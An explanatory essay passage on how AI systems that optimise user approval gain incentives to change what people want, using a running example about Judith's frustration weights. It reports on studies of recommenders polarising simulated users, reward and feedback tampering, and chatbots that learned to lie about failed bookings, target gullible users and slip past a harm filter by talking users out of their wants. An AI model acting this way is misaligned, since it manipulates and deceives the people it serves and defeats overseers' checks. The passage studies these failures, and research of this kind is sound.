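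These estimates would also miss any harm that a person had not yet discovered, such as the death of the gardener's tulips. They would assign a frustration weight of zero to Jason, who doesn't mind never becoming an architect. That weight is right on the Aversion View but wrong on the Frustration View.

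## When a learner gains by changing desires

A machine that acts for Judith can raise its score by getting her what she wants, but it may also be able to raise it by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it scored better by soothing her worries than by encouraging good habits. So it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

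The standard form of reinforcement learning cannot easily describe what happened to Alice, because it has one reward function for the whole problem.

### Reward functions that can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard form, usually called a Markov decision process (MDP), to a *Dynamic Reward MDP*. The extended version keeps the states and actions and adds a set of *cognitive states*, written θ. A cognitive state includes everything in a person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as desires, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

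The machine's actions can now change the person as well as the world, and a person can give the same event different rewards at different times. In Judith's case, θ could be her two weights for one desire. While θ is (5, 5), satisfaction scores +5 and frustration scores −5. If θ changes to (5, 1), frustration scores only −1.

Someone still has to decide which θ to use for each event. The *real-time objective* scores each moment by the desires the person has at that moment, whatever caused them:

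total = R(step 0, scored by θ₀) + R(step 1, scored by θ₁) + … + R(step H − 1, scored by θ at that step)

H is the *planning horizon*, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this objective. The reward for these systems is usually a click or some other sign of engagement, which depends on the user's frame of mind at the time.

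This objective has a problem, although it sounds reasonable because it judges each moment by the desires the person has at that moment. Suppose a man named Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His rewards are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
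|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Doing nothing for H steps scores 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 on the first step and +100 on each later one. Over two steps that totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, but over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. For three or more steps, the best policy under the real-time objective is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. In his natural state, Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he had already become a believer.

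Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in another story, about Diana, who is lying on the couch looking at her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she feels energetic she is glad of the nudges. Someone who objects to what happens to Bob may well approve of what happens to Diana. The mathematics can therefore show that a system gains by changing a person without showing that the change is bad.

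### When an objective rewards influence

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy for it influences the person. With a horizon of two steps, the real-time objective creates no incentive to influence Bob, because the best policy is to leave him alone.

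This definition includes side effects. Suppose a system's only goal is to behave as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change what people want. The system then has an influence incentive, even though changing people does not improve its score. Carroll and colleagues chose a broad definition because side effects can also do harm. They admit that it is often hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for a real system.

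Their main theorem gives conditions under which the real-time objective is certain to create an influence incentive. It covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, two cognitive states and no randomness. The person starts in one cognitive state, moves to the other only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and cannot move back. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without causing it, then every best policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough.

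The proof works because the system takes a loss only once, when it changes the person, but gains at every later step. Bob's case falls outside the theorem, since he can return to his natural state, but the arithmetic is similar. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores 110 less than doing nothing, and each later step gains 90, so the system is ahead by the third step. If the first one were worth −10,000 to him instead of −100, the system would still be ahead by the 113th step, so a person's horror at the prospect of being changed can delay the net gain but can't remove the incentive.

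### Longer and shorter horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether a system should look only a step or two ahead, and Carroll and colleagues explain why by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It allows forms of influence that take many steps, such as gradually getting a user addicted. It gives the system time to regain any score it loses at first by influencing the user, as in Bob's case. But it also makes later losses count toward the score. A misleading headline wins a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

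An incentive to influence people can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one problem that Carroll and colleagues constructed, a system earns 1 a step by leaving a person alone. If it influences the person, it earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, and 1 less on each step after that. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait might also make it worthwhile for the system to addict users, so no single horizon is safe for every system.

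### Helping Judith or changing her

Carroll and colleagues do not divide a desire into two weights, but their model can be applied to s and f directly. Suppose Judith wants a place in the county team each season. Her weights are an s of 5 and an f of 5, and she has an even chance of getting in. Her expected welfare from the desire is

V = (0.5 × 5) − (0.5 × 5) = 0

A machine can coach her, which raises her chance to 0.7, or persuade her that missing out hardly matters, which lowers f to 1. Suppose coaching takes time and effort worth 1.5 on the same scale, and persuasion takes 0.3.

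| What the machine does | Chance of a place | f | Expected welfare | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coaches her | 0.7 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Persuades her | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Before costs, coaching and persuasion are worth 2 each, so the real-time objective gives the machine no reason to prefer coaching. Doing both is worth 3.2 rather than 4, because each makes the other less valuable. Coaching raises Judith's chance by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 times her stake. Her stake is 10 at first, so coaching is worth 2. Persuasion cuts her stake to 6, which lowers the value of coaching to 1.2. Since coaching costs 1.5, a machine that had persuaded Judith would stop coaching her.

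Persuasion is worth more when Judith is more likely to be disappointed. Lowering f by an amount d is worth (1 − q)d, where 1 − q is the probability of frustration. If her chance of a place were only 0.1, persuasion would be worth 3.6, while raising her chance by 0.2 would be worth 2. If the machine could guarantee her a place, persuasion would be worth nothing. The machine therefore gains most by persuading people whose desires are least likely to be satisfied. It could also raise its score by making Judith more enthusiastic about success. Raising s by d is worth qd, which is largest for desires that are likely to be satisfied.

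The theorem applies if we remove the randomness, so that Judith gets a place in exactly seven seasons out of ten when she has coaching. Suppose also that persuasion is permanent and that coaching has no running cost. Her best average is then 2 a season without persuasion and 3.2 with it. Over enough seasons, every best policy includes persuading her, however unpleasant she finds it. Even if the conversation took 30 off her total, the extra 1.2 a season would make up for it in 25 seasons.

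This result depends on scoring Judith by the weights she has after the conversation. A machine that kept using her original f of 5 would gain nothing by talking her out of it.

### How the assumed split directs the machine

In that example the machine knew both weights. In practice, it would have to assume how the stake divides into s and f, because ordinary choices reveal only the stake. The formula for V can be rewritten to show how much depends on the assumption:

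V = (s + f) × (q − q*)

Here q* is the break-even chance, f/(s + f). Anyone who assumes a split also assumes a value for q*. The table gives the value of having a desire with a stake of 6.

| Assumed s and f | Break-even chance | V at a chance of 0.1 | V at a chance of 0.5 | V at a chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 1/6 | −0.4 | +2 | +4.4 |
| 3 and 3 | 1/2 | −2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 1 and 5 | 5/6 | −4.4 | −2 | +0.4 |

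If a desire has an even chance of being satisfied, a machine that assumes a weight of 5 for satisfaction and 1 for frustration gains 2 on average by planting the desire in someone who lacks it. With the weights reversed, the machine gains 2 on average by removing the desire from someone who has it. If both weights are 3, it gains nothing by doing either. Machines with these three sets of weights could have learned from the same records and could predict people's behaviour equally well.

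A mistake could do harm on a large scale without anyone noticing. If a machine assumes weights of 5 and 1 when the true weights are 1 and 5, it counts each planted desire as a gain of 2 when it is really a loss of 2. People who acquire the desire will then pursue it as the machine predicted, so their behaviour seems to confirm the machine was right.

Philosophical views about frustration would have even stronger effects if designers built them into a machine. The machine would gain by removing almost any desire if it followed Fehige's antifrustrationism, and by creating almost any desire if it gave frustration no weight.

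Equal weights are neutral only when a desire's chance of being satisfied is exactly 1/2. Below that, the machine gains by weakening or removing the desire, and above it by strengthening or planting one. Equal weights therefore favour swapping desires that are hard to satisfy for easier ones. For example, replacing a desire that has a 0.1 chance with one that has a 0.9 chance and the same stake of 6 raises the score from −2.4 to +2.4.

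Carroll and colleagues describe a similar swap in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where a person and a robot make soup together. The person gets extra reward for doing tasks she enjoys, and doing a task makes her enjoy it more. At first she cares only about delivering finished soups, but each soup needs three onions, so she would have three times as many chances to earn the extra reward if she enjoyed handling onions instead. A robot following the real-time objective would have an incentive to block her way to the plates until she gave up and started on the onions.

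The assumed split between the weights also affects whether a machine can detect that it has made someone less easily frustrated. When Judith's f falls from 5 to 1, her stake falls from 10 to 6. A learner that saw only her choices and assumed equal weights would conclude that both weights had fallen to 3. At a 0.7 chance of a place, it would lower its estimate of her welfare from 2 to 1.2, although her welfare had risen from 2 to 3.2, so it would have a reason not to persuade her to mind frustration less. A machine gains by making people immune to frustration only if its score responds specifically to frustration, for instance through complaints or mood ratings.

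Comparing scores from before and after a change is also a problem. Carroll and colleagues give an example where the real-time objective favors influencing a person who, in both of their cognitive states, would prefer the system to do nothing. In the original state, doing nothing is worth 5 and influence is worth 0. In the other state, doing nothing is worth 25 and influence is worth 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last scores 185, because it keeps them in the state with the larger numbers.

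Those larger numbers might not reflect stronger desires, because a machine that keeps β fixed will mistake more consistent choices for larger stakes. It could then raise its score on any desire with a positive V by making Judith more predictable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that recommender systems could have a different incentive to make users more predictable, since predictability can help increase engagement.

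### What the incentive requires

A machine that correctly measures both weights gains by lowering f instead of helping under four conditions:

- Its objective scores people by desires that it has itself shaped.
- It has the power to shape them.
- Its horizon is long enough to recover the cost.
- Shaping a desire is cheaper than satisfying it.

Systems vary greatly in their power to shape desires. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence people easily often will. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the demands on a system should grow with its influence. A simple model of what people want might be enough for a system whose effects are slight and temporary, but one that stays with a person and adapts to them needs stronger guarantees. By this standard, a route planner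 would need less scrutiny than a companion that talks to Judith every evening.

The horizon can be short. If a few kind words after a defeat lower f at once, a machine can benefit by looking ahead only to the next match. The condition about cost matters only when the machine has to choose between coaching and persuasion. If it has time for both, persuasion only needs to cost less than the 1.2 it still adds after coaching.

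A system may also fail to act on an incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little data, too little training and a training process that settles on a worse strategy. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems act on such incentives. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that rewarding a system for acting against a user's true preferences is already a failure of alignment, which would make the incentive a design fault even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

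### Less frustration or fewer signs of it

A machine that measures frustration through complaints and mood ratings can improve its score without changing f, by keeping complaints and low ratings from being counted.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a machine can interfere with its own reward. *Feedback tampering* means influencing how people train or update the reward function. *Input tampering* means corrupting the information the reward function receives about the world. A self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stopped driving.

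Hiding Judith's frustration could be tampering with feedback or with input, depending on how the machine uses the signs of it. Suppose the machine estimates f from a survey at the end of each season. If it answers every complaint with twenty tedious questions until she stops complaining, it is tampering with feedback, because her survey answers determine its estimate. Suppose instead that the machine has a fixed reward function whose input is a camera image of her expression. If it dims the lights whenever she looks upset, it is tampering with the input.

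Persuasion and concealment can produce the same score with very different results for Judith. Suppose her chance of a place is 0.5 and the measured value of f falls from 5 to 1, so the machine's score is 2. If the machine persuaded her, her expected welfare is also 2. If it only silenced her, her f is still 5 and her expected welfare is still 0. In that case she may also lose her coaching, which is still worth 2 to her, because the machine now values it at 1.2, less than the 1.5 it costs.

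Everitt and colleagues show how such an incentive arises in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner's best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything, so it scores well by changing what is rewarded.

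Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function in terms of conditions that its users expect to hold, such as the agent not interfering with the feedback. Whether persuasion counts as tampering therefore depends on what Judith and the designers expect. If they expect only that she answers freely, persuading her is not tampering, because her new answers correctly report a lower f, but it is tampering if they also expect the machine to leave her attitude to defeat alone. The definition doesn't specify which conditions they should choose. The analysis also assumes a fixed task, whereas persuasion changes what Judith wants the machine to do.

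Her choices can help tell the two apart. If f really falls from 5 to 1, her stake falls from 10 to 6, and she should be willing to pay less for a guaranteed place in the team. If the machine has only stopped her complaining, her stake is still 10 and she should be willing to pay as much as before. An auditor could compare her survey answers with what she spends on practice. This works only if s, her reliability and the value of money to her have not changed, but a sharp drop in complaints with no drop in effort would be a good reason to investigate.

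### A learner that treats desires as fixed

Most methods for learning rewards treat a person's reward function as unknown but fixed. An objector could say that such a learner has no incentive to change anyone. If the machine believes that Judith's f is 5 whatever it does, it has no reason to plan to lower f by persuading her.

Everitt and colleagues prove something close to this for agents that try to maximise a person's true reward function and treat what the person says or does only as evidence about it. They assume that the evidence does not itself affect the world or the reward, and that it carries no information about how the world works. Under these assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. By definition, the agent also cannot alter the true reward function. The result therefore covers a machine that might tamper with Judith's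 answers, but not one that could change what she wants.

Such a learner can also misinterpret a change it caused by accident. Suppose a casual remark by the learner lowers Judith's f from 5 to 1. Because the learner assumes that her desires are fixed, it treats her new answers as evidence that she never minded defeat very much. Everitt and colleagues add that the Boltzmann rule does not describe evidence that the agent has tampered with, so a learner that relies on the rule could misinterpret such evidence too.

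The more serious reply is that training can reward influence that nobody modelled. Suppose a system tries different messages on Judith after her defeats, and she gives higher ratings in the weeks after the consoling ones. Training then makes consoling messages more likely, even if the system has no representation of a frustration weight and its designers wrote down a single fixed reward function. The ratings come from Judith as she is when she gives them, so training still optimizes the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that this already applies to recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the way users' preferences change is part of the environment the system learns to exploit.

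Making the system short-sighted does not reliably prevent this. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose one item at a time but predict a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching. YouTube was using a measure of this kind, the watch time of a whole session, in 2016. The developers repeat three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the long-term measure for each item the system could recommend.
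2. Recommend whatever has the highest prediction.
3. Record what users do, and train the model again on the new records.

If a recommendation makes users easier to please later in the session, the new records will include that benefit and the next model will favour that recommendation. Carroll and colleagues show that if predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

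Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to influence people and hiding it. Designers can remove the incentive, for instance by limiting what the system can do or by penalising influence heavily. They can hide it by having the system plan as though its actions had no effect on people. Treating desires as fixed hides the incentive, but training on later reactions can reveal it again.

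The objection is strongest for a machine that learns Judith's desires once, plans from that record and never trains on her later reactions, because persuading her to mind less would not raise its score. But the record goes out of date, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that systems tied to people's past preferences become steadily less aligned as circumstances change.

Even this machine could change people while pursuing what they first wanted. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. A machine that kept to his original ambition would encourage him to write, and would continue after he had come to hate poetry, even though each further step was worth −10 by his new standards.

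## Evidence that trained systems shape the people they serve

Researchers have tested whether trained systems act on an incentive to change people by looking for effects on what people believe, what they do, what they want and how much they mind not getting it. A change in f would be an effect of the last kind, which is the hardest to observe.

### Simulated recommenders

The early experiments used simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read from the program. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who choose items from a list by the Boltzmann rule and value an item more the better it matches their preferences. After each choice, a user's preferences drift towards the kind of item she expects to see, because such preferences will be easier to satisfy. Some preferences also make her choices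 more consistent than others do, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving her towards those preferences.

One recommender maximised engagement with only the next item, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The researchers then scored, in three ways, the items that users chose.

| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender |
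|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences she would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender did better on the real-time objective (top row). Judged by the users' initial preferences, however, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The long-term recommender had pushed their preferences into one narrow region. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction but less far, so looking only one step ahead did not prevent influence.

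This is a change in desire, but the researchers built in both how preferences shift and the reward for shifting them. They say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would respond to that incentive, and that it may not do so in other settings. Each simulated user also has a single value for each item, so the model contains no separate frustration weight that a recommender could lower.

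Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on articles from each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

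With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out where the user stood.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more partisan.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it gave them what they already liked. It also followed the three phases with users who were not part of its training.

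The arithmetic resembles the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Each time the recommender shows the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one, it loses 0.3 expected clicks. If her chance of clicking on left-wing articles later rises from 0.4 to 0.75, each one brings 0.35 more expected clicks. If it takes seven right-wing articles to produce that rise, the recommender loses 2.1 expected clicks and recovers them with the next six left-wing articles.

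The recommender had only a count of what it had shown and what the user had clicked, with no representation of anyone's politics. Training still repeatedly produced a policy that depended on changing the user, although a cruder policy that made no deliberate use of polarisation earned similar rewards. This supports the view that training can reward a system for influencing users even if nobody modelled that influence.

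It is harder to say what changed in these users. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but the simulation contains only probabilities of clicking, so strictly the result is a change in behaviour. A real reader who clicked more on her own side's articles might have become more enthusiastic about her side or more afraid of the other. Her clicks could look the same in both cases, although enthusiasm would raise s and fear would raise f.

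### Language models trained on approval

Chatbots can influence people in more ways than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, a method that trains a model on single responses labelled good or bad.

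The experiment had four settings:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good experience if they went ahead.
- **Politics:** users approved of agreement with their views.
- **Booking:** users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool failed, and they could not see the failure.

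At first, the chatbot almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft, leaving out the dangers of smoking, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

Most people in therapy would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not rely on that hint. This chatbot scored no differently from the original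 on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Such targeting would make a change in frustration weights hard to notice. If one player in fifty at Judith's club rated a chatbot highly for saying that losing doesn't matter, the chatbot might learn to say so only to that player. An auditor who tested the chatbot with typical players would find nothing wrong.

The booking setting comes closest to the worry about f, because it involves a desire that the machine cannot satisfy. The chatbot gets a poor rating when it admits the failure. It learned to lie, and also to make users doubt whether they wanted the booking at all, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. If the flight cannot be booked, a traveller is worse off by f while she still wants it, and returns to the indifference baseline once she stops wanting it. If the chatbot lies to her instead, she is still worse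 off by f, at least on standard desire theories, but doesn't know it.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, which was the more obvious way to avoid complaints. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which avoids complaints by changing what they want. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the chatbot's results on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

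The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if training can produce justifications like these, a chatbot's claim that Judith will be happier if she cares less about winning is weak evidence that she will be.

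The lies about bookings would give real users false beliefs, and the advice about smoking would change their behaviour. The therapy conversations encourage desires that users already have. Talking a traveller out of her flight is an attempt to change a desire, though it would probably reduce her attraction to the trip as well as her aversion to missing it. The experiment does not show whether any of this works on people, because it had no real users. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of people would give such ratings. They also trained their chatbots to look only one or two steps ahead. When they tried as many as ten steps, training was unstable and the harm was not noticeably worse.

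### Persuasion and advice in real conversations

Language models can persuade people, often better than other people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length.

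These results are relevant to whether a machine can influence people, which is one of the conditions for it to gain by lowering f. They don't show that it can lower f, because winning an argument about an issue mainly changes beliefs, and facts alone may do little to stop Judith dreading defeat.

Experiments with paid or recruited participants also do not establish what happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. On a test set, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

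The raters looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for this help. They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and they accepted the answer.

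The raters also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred:

| Kind of harm | Share of conversations with signs of it |
|---|---|
| The user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| The user acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| The user made a value judgement that was not their own | None found |

The study therefore provides evidence of changes in belief and behaviour, but not in desire. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the last row as proof that nothing happened, because they could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. For changes in desire, missing data isn't the only problem. Some users sent a message the chatbot had written, regretted it at once and told the chatbot that it didn't sound like them. Their regret showed that they still had their earlier values. If a chatbot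 changed what someone wanted, she might have nothing to regret, and if it lowered her f, she would have less to complain about. A search for regret and complaints is therefore most likely to miss the cases where the chatbot influenced the user most.

Users' ratings have a similar weakness. Users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users tended to give poor ratings when they seemed to have acted on what the chatbot told them. Ratings given before users experience the consequences could therefore reward help they later regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores responses during chatbot training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for harm.

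Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers do not know why. The models changed during that time, but the people who chose to send feedback may have changed too, or users may have come to trust chatbots more.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Detecting a change in desire requires following the same people over time and comparing them with others who had a different experience. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship. At one extreme it was warm and claimed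 to have feelings and experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

People at first found the relationship-seeking versions much more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Other measures went the opposite way:

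- Participants with relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month for everyone, but faster with those versions.
- They became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points compared with the relationship-avoiding group. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.
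- They were no better off on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing.

The greater inclination to seek companionship is evidence that real people's desires changed, although it rests on what they said they would do. Among participants, 23% grew sadder about parting with the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. Spending the month with relationship-seeking versions also made people more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious.

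Kirk and colleagues treat sadness at parting as a sign of "wanting", which they contrast with "liking". It could also be a sign of frustration, since someone who wants to keep talking and has to stop is not getting what she wants. On that reading, the friendly chatbot made people mind its absence more while they enjoyed talking to it less. Suppose Judith's desire to talk to it began with an s of 5 and an f of 1 and ended with 3 for each. Her stake would still be 6, so she would be as keen as ever to get a conversation, but her break-even chance would have risen from 1/6 to 1/2.

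There are several reasons to doubt this reading. The growth in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so their situation may have changed more than their weights. Sadness may also be disappointment at losing something attractive, which Pallies leaves out of f. And nobody compared the participants' mood after a conversation with what it would have been if they had never wanted one.

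If this reading is right, f rose, whereas the worry about persuasion was that a machine would lower it. Both can happen, depending on how the machine is scored. A companion scored on whether Judith returns does better when she has more at stake in returning, and one way to raise that stake is to make its absence painful. A companion scored on whether she reports a good mood after a match does better when defeat hurts her less. One product could be scored in both ways, and could make her more dependent on it while making her care less about tennis.

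The trial also does not show that training produces such effects, since the researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves. But they argue that ordinary training pushes chatbots towards warmth because it relies on people's reactions to single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing. They rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the previous year's. On a scale where 0 was the experimental chatbot's normal behaviour and 1 was its friendliest version, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, and attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5.

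### Measuring a change in how much people mind

None of these experiments or field studies measures a frustration weight. To measure one, a study would need to record people's disappointment repeatedly as a desire went unmet, with and without the system, and separately track their attraction to the desired thing.

A series of prize draws would suit this purpose. For example, a tennis association could hold a draw every two weeks in which half of the members who enter win a free coaching session. Chance picks the winners, so losers do not differ from winners in skill or temperament, and the assistant cannot affect the result. Researchers could randomly divide the members into three groups: one with no assistant, one with an assistant that never changes, and one with an assistant that developers retrain on its users' ratings after each draw.

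Before a draw, each member would say how much she looks forward to winning, how much she dreads losing and how likely she thinks she is to win. She would also state the most she would pay to turn a certain loss into a certain win, which measures her stake. She would report her mood on the evening of the draw and again a few days later. Some draws would offer things she had said she didn't care about, and her mood after those would be the indifference baseline. Because the baseline is her own mood, a gloomy temperament would not make her f look larger.

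Researchers could not rely on disappointment alone, because it can shrink for several reasons. Each entry in the table compares a member who has used the assistant with what she would have been like without it.

| What the assistant changed | Looking forward to winning | Expected chance of winning | Reported drop in mood after losing | Price for a certain win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much she minds losing | Same | Same | Smaller | Lower |
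| The desire as a whole | Less | Same | Smaller | Lower |
| Her expectations | Same | Lower | Smaller | Same |
| Only what she reports | Same | Same | Smaller | Same |

The pattern in the top row would be evidence of a lower f. Random assignment also helps with the price, since every group should have about the same share of members who run short of cash.

Suppose losing a draw lowers members' mood by 4 points at the start. After six months, the drop would be 3.5 points without an assistant, because people get used to losing, 3 points with the unchanging assistant, and 2 points with the retrained one. Having an assistant would then account for half a point, and training on ratings for another point. If moods after a loss have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 250 losers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. If half the entrants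 lose, the three groups would need about 1,500 people in total, fewer than in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The researchers should make the assistant unavailable after some of the draws and test everyone again a month after withdrawing it. Comfort can improve someone's mood for an evening without changing how much she minds losing. If the smaller drop in mood disappeared when the assistant was unavailable, the assistant would have been comforting people, not changing their weights.

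Even a clear result would measure f only if certain theories are true. On the Frustration View, losing harms a member who wants the coaching, however calmly she takes it. A free tennis lesson also matters much less than a friendship, and weights for small desires may be easier to change. Researchers could hardly assign people at random to an assistant that might make them care less about losing their friends. To study desires like that, they would have to follow people who already use such assistants and account for how they differ from other people.

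## Whether a person made immune to frustration is better off

The two weights imply what Pruss calls an "algorithm for a good life", which is to acquire many new desires with a large s and a small f, and to work on old desires until they also have a large s and a small f. Suppose Judith acquires a hundred new desires, each with an s of 10, an f of 0.1 and a 1 in 10 chance of satisfaction. Each is worth (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 0.1), or +0.91. Together they are worth +91, although about ninety of them will be frustrated.

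The advice about old desires matters more for a machine that serves Judith. Her desire to keep her friend has an s of 2 and an f of 4. If she has a 9 in 10 chance of keeping him, the desire has an expected value of +1.4. With an s of 6 and an f of 0, its expected value would be +5.4, and if he died she would return to the indifference baseline instead of falling to −4.

Pruss rejects the advice because it would produce an inhuman person, who gains a great deal if her friends live and stay loyal but loses nothing if they die or betray her. He argues that the best kind of friendship requires vulnerability, which the algorithm removes.

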